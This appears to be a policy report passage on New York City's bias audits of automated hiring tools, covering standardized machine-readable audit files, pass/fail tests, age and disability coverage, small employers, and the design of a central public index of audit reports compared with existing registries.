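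The results for very small groups could also go in the confidential file, but until New York amends its rule, all of Brackwell's counts have to be public, including the count of seven Native Hawaiian men.

### A format that computers can read

A machine-readable file labels each value so a program can find it without a person interpreting the page. The published audits were mostly PDFs and web pages, and Gerchick and colleagues had to write special functions to handle tables with headings on several lines or rows that continued on the next page. Some audits gave the month but not the day data collection started, so the researchers entered the first of the month.

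With one row per group, as in the researchers' dataset, the record for Brackwell's Black applicants might look like this:

```json
{
  "dataset_id": "brackwell-claims-2026-08",
  "tool": "FitOrder",
  "version": "6.3",
  "job": "claims adjuster",
  "stage": "first screening",
  "data_type": "historical",
  "data_start": "2026-01-05",
  "data_end": "2026-08-31",
  "cutoff": 70,
  "selection_is_favourable": true,
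  "race": "Black or African American",
  "sex": "all",
  "applied": 400,
  "selected": 110,
  "comparator": "White",
  "impact_ratio": 0.765,
  "ratio_status": "reported"
}
```

Three of these fields solve less obvious problems. The dataset identifier would reveal when two employers had posted the same results, which Gerchick and colleagues had to infer by looking for rows with the same tool, group, number of applications, ratio and dates. The field on whether selection is favourable would prevent a program from treating a plagiarism flag like an invitation to an interview. The last field would show whether a ratio is blank because the auditor left it out or because nobody in the group applied.

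A program could also reject a file before anyone posts it if the numbers don't add up. This check would have caught the mismatched Hispanic figures in the Department's own résumé example.

Once a vendor has set up the export, each new file should cost very little. The public summary should still be an ordinary web page, and blind applicants should be able to use it because the law concerns discrimination in hiring. Gerchick and colleagues want audits to meet accessibility standards so that people who use screen readers can read them.

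### Should the report carry a verdict or a passing mark?

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino complain that a tool can fall short of the four-fifths rule without consequence, and they want policymakers to set and enforce clear metrics. Gerchick and colleagues do not propose a minimum ratio, but they want auditors to follow published guidelines and state a conclusion that job seekers can understand.

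A passing mark is attractive because most applicants won't interpret an interval, and an employer that faces no consequence may ignore a bad result. But Brackwell's figures show how much the verdict would depend on the choice of test:

| Test | Brackwell's result |
|---|---|
| No ratio in the race table may be below 0.8 | Fails |
| No ratio may be both below 0.8 and statistically significant | Fails |
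| No group's whole confidence interval may be below 0.8 | Passes |
| No ratio at the median may be below 0.8 for Black applicants | Passes |

The strictest version would require all fourteen combinations of race and sex to have an impact ratio of at least 0.8. Four of Brackwell's groups in that table have 14 people or fewer, so at least one ratio would almost certainly fall below 0.8 even if the tool treated everyone identically. Large employers with few applicants from some groups would fail year after year, and readers would learn to ignore the result.

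Employers can also change the audit result without changing the tool. If Brackwell lowered its cut-off to the median, its impact ratio for Black applicants would rise from 0.76 to 0.82. Recruiters would then have to reject many more people themselves, and no audit would cover their decisions.

People also disagree about what a tool should have to achieve. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's firm compares its clients' results with census data to measure how close they come to "representative hires". By their figures, about 28 percent of New Yorkers are Hispanic. Hispanic people make up 19 percent of Brackwell's applicants of known race and 18 percent of those who advanced. Hispanic applicants would therefore be the most underrepresented group by a census benchmark, although almost all of that shortfall arose before the tool scored anyone. The impact ratio points instead to Black applicants,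 whose share of applications matches their share of the city's population.

A law could require the auditor to answer a few fixed questions instead of giving a single verdict. The auditor would state whether the records were complete, whether the tool reproduced its past scores, whether any impact ratio is below 0.8, and whether chance could explain a ratio that low. For Brackwell, the auditor would report that it found no missing records, that the scores matched, and that the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.76, which chance is unlikely to explain.

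After an unfavourable answer, the employer could be required to explain the disparity and say what it would do about it, even if that was "nothing, because the tool predicts performance well". This would be a weaker remedy than requiring a passing mark, but it would not punish an employer for a disparity in a group of seven people or encourage it to adjust a cut-off just to reach 0.80. Discrimination law, which lets the employer defend its tool, would still determine whether a disparity is unlawful.

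If a legislature wants a number in the law, it should write both the number and the test into the statute. A law that referred only to "the federal standard" would become ambiguous if the EEOC dropped the four-fifths rule and other agencies kept it.

### Age and disability

Gerchick and colleagues want audits to cover age, disability and pregnancy as well as race and sex, the only categories Local Law 144 covers. They found that almost no auditor had gone beyond the required groups voluntarily. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, criticised the law's narrow coverage when the City Council passed it. Fortune (2021) described bias by age and disability, which the law leaves out, as "trickier-to-detect".

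Age is the easier of the two to collect. Employers seldom ask for it, partly because a question about age can look like evidence of discrimination. But an employer that already collects race and sex on a separate form, which recruiters never see, could ask for an age band on the same form.

Age bands matter because US law protects workers aged 40 or over from age discrimination, and treating them as a single group can hide a low selection rate among the oldest applicants. Suppose a tool advances 340 of 1,000 applicants under 40, 105 of 300 aged 40 to 54, and 20 of 100 aged 55 or over. The impact ratio for everyone aged 40 or over is 0.92. With three bands, the ratio for the oldest group is 0.57.

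Disability is much harder, and federal policy has just made it more so. Federal contractors had to invite applicants to say whether they had a disability until September 21, 2026, when a rule from OFCCP, the Labor Department office that oversees contractors, ended the requirement. *OFCCP Ends Disability Utilization Goals and Inquiries into Disability* (Goldstein, 2026) explains that the office now reads the Americans with Disabilities Act as barring employers from asking applicants about disability, without exception. According to Williams Mullen, the rule also forbids employers to use the old form and ends the related calculations on applicants and hires. A city that ordered employers to ask would force them to choose between its law and OFCCP's reading of the Act.

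Even with the data, a single selection rate for disabled people would be a poor measure, because it could look acceptable for a tool that excludes people with a particular disability. A timed game might exclude someone who uses a screen reader but suit someone who is deaf, and a video interview might do the reverse.

Auditors can learn more by testing the tool. They could submit pairs of applications that differ only in a detail that might suggest disability or pregnancy, such as membership of a disability support organisation or a career gap. They could also pay disabled people to take the assessment and report where it stopped them. Neither method requires questioning real applicants, but both require access to the tool. Testing with a handful of people can also reveal a barrier without showing how common it is.

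Employers could also publish how many people asked for another process or an accommodation, how many got one and how long it took. These totals would not measure bias, and a low number of requests might only mean that applicants didn't know they could ask. But an employer that received 40 requests and granted none would need to explain why.

### Small employers

Local Law 144 has no exemption for small employers, so a firm with 30 staff has to use the categories of a federal form that most private employers had to file only if they had at least 100 employees.

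In October, the US Chamber of Commerce objected more broadly to the City Council's new AI bills. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) argues that overlapping rules burden small businesses and that the city should establish standards before it enforces them. The Chamber is a lobby group and its testimony is not specifically about bias audits, but the point about standards applies to them. A small firm would spend less following a fixed template than paying a lawyer to interpret a vague duty.

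Most of the template's technical fields describe the tool, so the vendor could fill them in once for all its customers. The employer would add the job, the stage of hiring, the cut-off, its own dates and its response. But Local Law 144 places no duty on vendors, so a new law would have to require them to supply their part. Otherwise a small customer would have little leverage to get it.

Small employers should not have to publish ratios based on a few dozen applicants, because those ratios would be too uncertain to interpret and could identify people in the smaller racial groups. An employer below a minimum number of applicants, perhaps a few hundred a year, could post the vendor's pooled results for similar jobs and send its own counts to the regulator. The regulator could combine the counts from all the small employers that used the same version of the tool and publish the total.

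Small firms should not be exempt from the whole disclosure. Their applicants still need to know which tool assessed them and where to complain, and those fields take minutes to fill in. The minimum should depend on the number of applicants, not employees, because a company with 20 employees can receive thousands of applications for a single remote job.

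## Should there be a central index of audit reports?

Even a complete report is of little use if nobody can find it. Local Law 144 leaves audit summaries scattered across employers' websites. A central index would register and keep every mandated audit artifact in one public, searchable place. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send their audits to the enforcing agency, which would publish them on one page.

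### What the lack of an index has cost

Six researchers spent hundreds of hours over more than a year finding, saving and copying out 44 reports. Even at 200 hours, that is about four and a half hours per report. Another report disappeared before they could save it. A standard filing form would have made most of this work unnecessary.

Others, including the Cornell students, were doing the same search, and even the Department relied on other people's lists. According to Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law*, reporters at the Cybersecurity Law Report had found five companies' results by mid-September 2023, using tips from lawyers and auditors as well as their own searches.

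Applicants are worse off than any of these searchers because they have less time and don't know what to look for. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes the Cornell study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the documents.

### The volunteers' tracker

In late 2023, some of the researchers behind the 44-report study started a public tracker of the audits they had found. The ACLU and its New York affiliate, the NYCLU, keep it on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The tracker links to copies in a web archive, so a report stays available at a fixed address after the employer replaces it. McCormack and Schwarz write for the NYCLU in *Biased Algorithms are Deciding Who Gets Hired* that the tracker also holds reports that employers posted and later removed.

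The tracker lists a report only if someone notices it. The NYCLU asks applicants to send in audits it has missed, and anyone can add one directly. The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *Tracking Local Law 144 bias audits*, listed the project as active in 2026.

Volunteers can save only what employers choose to post, and only if they save it before it changes. They can't make an employer explain why a report has disappeared, so a reader can't tell whether the employer stopped using the tool or disliked the figures. They also have no list of the employers required to have an audit. The ACLU, which campaigns for a stronger law, has no obligation to maintain the tracker for as long as people might need it.

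### What an index would have to get right

The Department is the obvious recipient because it enforces the law and could act on a missing filing, but its record raises doubts. DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that an existing audit complies, since the Department's past reviews may have missed legal defects. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that, according to the State Comptroller, the city also still has no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use and relies on the agencies to report them. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability was due by June and has six budgeted positions, but its job is to examine the agencies' tools, not private employers'.

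The best arrangement is probably for the Department to receive the filings and for the city's technology staff to run the website. Storing a few thousand files is easy, but getting employers to file when they haven't is harder, and only the enforcing agency can do it.

Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register a compliant audit before using a tool. If an official had to approve each audit first, a small agency could hold up hiring for months, and its approval would look like a certificate of fairness. If the index only checked that the file was complete and the arithmetic was correct, it could issue a registration number within seconds, which would be enough to prove when the employer filed. Employers could then print the number in each job advertisement, so applicants would not have to search for the audit.

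The report itself would contain the fields set out in the previous section. The index needs only a few more, mainly to connect one report to another:

| Field | What it lets a reader do |
|---|---|
| A fixed number for the employer | Find all of its filings, even if its name changes |
| A fixed number for the tool | Find every audit of the same product |
| A fixed number for the audit | See which employers rely on it |
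| Time of filing, recorded by the index | Check that the employer filed before using the tool |
| Status: in use, replaced or withdrawn | Learn why a report is no longer current |
| Number of the report it replaces | Compare one year with the next |
| A digital fingerprint of each file | Detect any later change |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from a file. If someone changes a single digit in the file, the program will calculate a different code.

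The audit number would show when several employers have posted the same audit. Suppose ten employers rely on one vendor's audit. At the moment, each may post its own copy. An index would list the audit once and link it to ten registrations, each with its own first-use date. If the vendor replaced the audit, each registration would stay linked to the old version until that employer filed again.

New versions of a report should never overwrite old ones. If an auditor finds a mistake, the corrected report should get its own address, and the first one should stay up with a note. An applicant rejected in February could then still find the figures that were current that month.

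### Statements of non-use

An index of audits alone would not end null compliance. An employer missing from it might have broken the law or had nothing to file. The city could distinguish the two cases by requiring every employer above a certain size to file either an audit or a statement that it uses no covered tool each year.

The Cornell search shows what this might achieve. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit, which left 253 unexplained. Suppose all of them had been under a duty to file, and the results were as follows:

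| Filing | Employers | What the Department could do |
|---|---|---|
| An audit | 14 | Check the audit |
| A statement that no software assesses applicants | 180 | Test a random sample |
| A statement that software assesses applicants but the law doesn't cover it | 52 | Read the reasons |
| Nothing | 21 | Send a notice, then a fine |

The figures after the first row are invented, but a regulator with 21 names and 52 explanations is in a much better position than one with 253 blanks. The duty would also reach employers that had never heard of the law. An employer that wanted to keep a bad audit private would have to publish it, stand out by filing nothing, or lie to the city.

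Arguments over scope would continue, because coverage depends partly on how much weight the employer gives the software. *Null Compliance* points out that a job seeker could meet the same vendor's tool at two companies and be protected by an audit at only one. The law provides no formal way to challenge a company's decision that its tool falls outside the definition. Most of the employers that replied to the Cornell researchers said they were not covered, and they would presumably say the same on a form.

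"We do not use an AEDT" is a legal conclusion, and an employer can sincerely believe it and be wrong. It would be better for the form to ask whether any software scores, ranks or sorts applicants, what the software is called, and whether its output counts for more than any other criterion. Factual answers like these are also easier for the city to compel under the First Amendment and easier to prove false.

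Naming the software would let the Department compare employers. If 40 companies registered an audit of a product and 60 others said they used it in a way the law doesn't cover, the Department would know to check those 60 claims, though some might be right. At present, nobody knows which employers use a product but consider themselves exempt.

The city would also need a list of employers that should file, so that the Department could tell which ones had not sent a statement. New York State's unemployment insurance records would be a good starting point, because the state collects contributions from employers.

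### Registries that already exist

Several public schemes collect reports that organisations must otherwise publish themselves, and their histories show which parts of the design matter most:

| Scheme | Where the document goes | Must organisations file it there? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Audit Clearinghouse | One federal website | Yes | Cannot identify organisations that failed to file |
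| UK modern slavery statement registry | The company's site and a government registry | Not yet | Filing in the registry is voluntary |
| US hospital price files | Each hospital's own site | No central filing | Readers must collect the files themselves |
| EU database of high-risk AI | One EU website | Yes, for vendors | Has no track record yet |

The closest model is the **Federal Audit Clearinghouse**, which Gerchick and colleagues cite. An organisation such as a city or charity that spends $1 million or more of federal money in a year must have an independent "single audit" of that spending and submit the results to the clearinghouse. The clearinghouse's *About our data* describes a record in two parts, the auditor's report as a PDF and a form with the main facts as structured data. Anyone can search the records, download them in bulk or access them through an API, and the site keeps a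 public log of corrections. The clearinghouse's *My audit submissions* shows that each report has its own number and each organisation has a fixed identifier.

The scheme has been running since 1985, when organisations mailed their reports on paper. It now receives about 40,000 a year, according to *Single Audits* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. GAO used the collected data to follow problems across years and organisations, which would have been impractical if the reports were spread across 40,000 websites. It linked $1.17 trillion of the $6.97 trillion that recipients spent directly from 2017 to 2021 to audit findings that were serious and repeated. It also found 213 problems from 2015 or earlier that were still unresolved in 2021.

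GAO also found faults that New York could avoid:

- Organisations typed in their own names each year, so one education department could appear in several forms, and a search for one form would miss the others.
- In 2018, one record had a federal programme number in the wrong format. The Census Bureau, which ran the site, left out its automatic check when it revised the form in 2019. There were 1,011 such errors that year and 2,524 in 2021.
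- The system could not identify organisations that should have filed and hadn't. GAO came across two audits that organisations had posted elsewhere but never submitted.

The last fault comes from the lack of a complete list of who must file. A city that spent $400,000 from each of two federal agencies had to file because its total exceeded the $750,000 threshold in force when GAO did its work, but neither agency knew about the other's money. GAO recommended that the agencies compile lists of missing filers, and the White House budget office agreed. GAO says the office had reported no progress by mid-February 2026. If the federal government can't identify every missing filer among the recipients of its own money, New York shouldn't expect an index to reveal every employer that ignores the law.

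**The UK registry** holds statements required by a law much like New York's. Since 2015, businesses with a turnover of £36 million or more have had to publish a yearly statement on their websites about modern slavery in their operations and supply chains. As in New York, outsiders collected the documents first. According to its *Modern slavery statements*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaigning charity, had gathered more than 16,000 by January 2021 and judged that 30 percent met the minimum requirements. The charity closed its registry when the government opened one.

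The official registry holds 24,107 statements covering 34,410 organisations, according to the Home Office's *Data about the modern slavery statement registry*. It handles shared documents well. In the Home Office's *Find modern slavery statements*, the entry for a small Spirit Energy subsidiary gives its company number and points to the group statement of Centrica, so readers can see that one document covers both. The registry also sends companies automatic email reminders a month, two weeks and one week before a statement is due, according to *Updates to modern slavery register* from the BRC, a retailers' association. New York could cheaply copy both the links to shared statements and the reminders.

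But organisations do not have to use the registry, and its data suggest that many file irregularly. For 2025, 32,648 registered organisations declared that the law required them to produce a statement, but only 13,544 reported one covering their policies, the most commonly covered topic that year. Some of the others may have published only on their own websites. The registry also has no headquarters location for 36 percent of organisations.

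Collecting the statements did not by itself change much. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a charity, concluded in *Six years on* (2021) that five years of statements showed no significant improvement in companies' policies or practice. It blamed the low standard of reporting and the lack of enforcement. The only sanction is a court order, and the law firm Linklaters says in *UK Government proposes mandatory disclosures and financial penalties* that it knows of no case in which the government has sought one.

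A bill now before Parliament would set the topics a modern slavery statement must cover and allow penalties of up to £1 million or 1 percent of turnover, whichever is greater, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Immigration and Asylum Bill transforms modern slavery reporting by businesses* (2026). In *Tackling modern slavery*, Browne Jacobson expects the government to make the registry compulsory too. The UK started with publication on each company's own site, added a voluntary registry six years later, and is only now moving towards content rules and fines. New York could make a central index of audit reports compulsory from the start.

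**The EU database** will list high-risk AI systems, including recruitment software. Vendors will register their products, but private employers will not register their use of them, and an entry is not an audit of results. The database would therefore complement a New York index, which would show who uses a tool and how applicants fare. The 2024 text of the EU's AI Act also required vendors to register some systems that they had judged *not* to be high-risk, which is close to a statement of non-use. The 2026 amendments postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so there is no experience to learn from yet.

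Europe has national registers of algorithms. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), which examines two German ones, argues that reporting would be much easier if national registers and the EU database could exchange data. Reporting in New York would also be easier if the index used the EU's product names and version numbers where they exist, because a vendor could then describe its tool once for both.

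### The objections

The federal scheme suggests that the cost of an index is manageable but continuing. The General Services Administration, which took over the Clearinghouse in 2023, set aside $10 million for the move, or $250 for each audit filed in a single year. Officials said this would buy only a basic version. A New York index would have far fewer filings and simpler records, though the cost per report could be higher. The greater danger is that the index would be neglected. The Census Bureau decided in 2020 that it could not afford to modernise the Clearinghouse, and the General Services Administration has warned that staff cuts will delay improvements. A filing fee would give New York's index its own income. If the index cost $500,000 a year and 1,000 employers registered audits, a $500 fee would cover the cost.

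False reassurance is harder to deal with. McCormack and Schwarz quote news coverage saying that companies had to "prove their AI tool is free from racial and gender bias". A city logo beside each report would encourage that mistake. Every entry should therefore state that the city has checked the report's format, not the tool, and show whether anyone has since reviewed the audit. The Clearinghouse has a similar gap, since its search results don't show whether an organisation has fixed the problems its auditor found (Congressional Research Service, *Searching the Federal Audit Clearinghouse*, 2025).

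Employers will also object, correctly, that an index would make it easier to sue them. A lawyer could find every employer with an impact ratio below 0.8 in one search. Those figures should already be public, so the index would reveal nothing that employers may legally withhold, but it would give them more reason not to publish. That is a reason to pair the index with statements of non-use, so that an employer that publishes neither an audit nor a statement stands out. An index could also help some defendants. An employer accused over a ratio of 0.78 could show that other audits of the same tool had similar results, although differences between applicants would limit the comparison.

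The most serious objection is that the city might build a well-organized index of bad audits. Filing did not guarantee quality in the federal scheme. According to GAO, the accountants' professional body found that 32 percent of the single audits it examined in its 2022 peer reviews fell short of professional standards in some material way. The government last published its own general check in 2007, covering 208 audits. Congress has since required regular checks, but by February 2026 the budget office had not told GAO which agency would lead the next one.

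A central index would have made it much easier to discover the New York audit in which the auditor generated scores at random, though it would not have prevented it. Researchers found that audit only after collecting the reports by hand. A complete collection also lets a regulator choose audits at random. The Department could examine one in twenty each year, for example, and publish its findings. Readers could learn more about the unexamined audits from this random sample than from a review of companies on someone else's list.

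### Cheaper options

Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a standard web address that ends the same way on every employer's site, such as `/local-law-144/audit/2026`. A program that tried one address per second could check 10,000 employers in under three hours. A federal rule requires something similar of hospitals. They have had to post their prices in a machine-readable file since 2021, and since 2024 they have also had to put a small text file in a fixed place on their websites that points to the price file.

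The hospital scheme works without a central collection partly because hospitals need licences, so anyone can get a list of the sites to check. New York has no such list of employers that use hiring tools. A reader who found no file at an employer's address would be as uncertain as one who finds no link now, and the employer could still replace the file without telling anyone.

| Option | Easy to find reports? | Keeps old versions? | Shows who has filed nothing? |
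|---|---|---|---|
| Standard address on each site | Yes, with a list of sites | Only if employers keep them | No |
| Public money for the volunteers' tracker | Partly | Yes, for reports it finds in time | No |
| Employers email the Department a link, which it posts | Yes | Only if the Department saves copies | No |
| Index with registration before use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Index with statements of non-use | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a list of employers |

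Posting the links that employers email to the Department is the cheapest improvement the city controls, and it could start with a spreadsheet. If employers also attached the file, the Department would have a permanent copy from the first day. The city could add registration numbers and automatic checks once it had settled on a format.

Statements of non-use would cost the most because thousands of employers with no tool to audit would have to file them. The city could start with employers of 500 or more people, which can answer three questions a year without much trouble, and count how many report using software that they say the law doesn't cover. If many do, the definition of an AEDT needs changing more than the index does.
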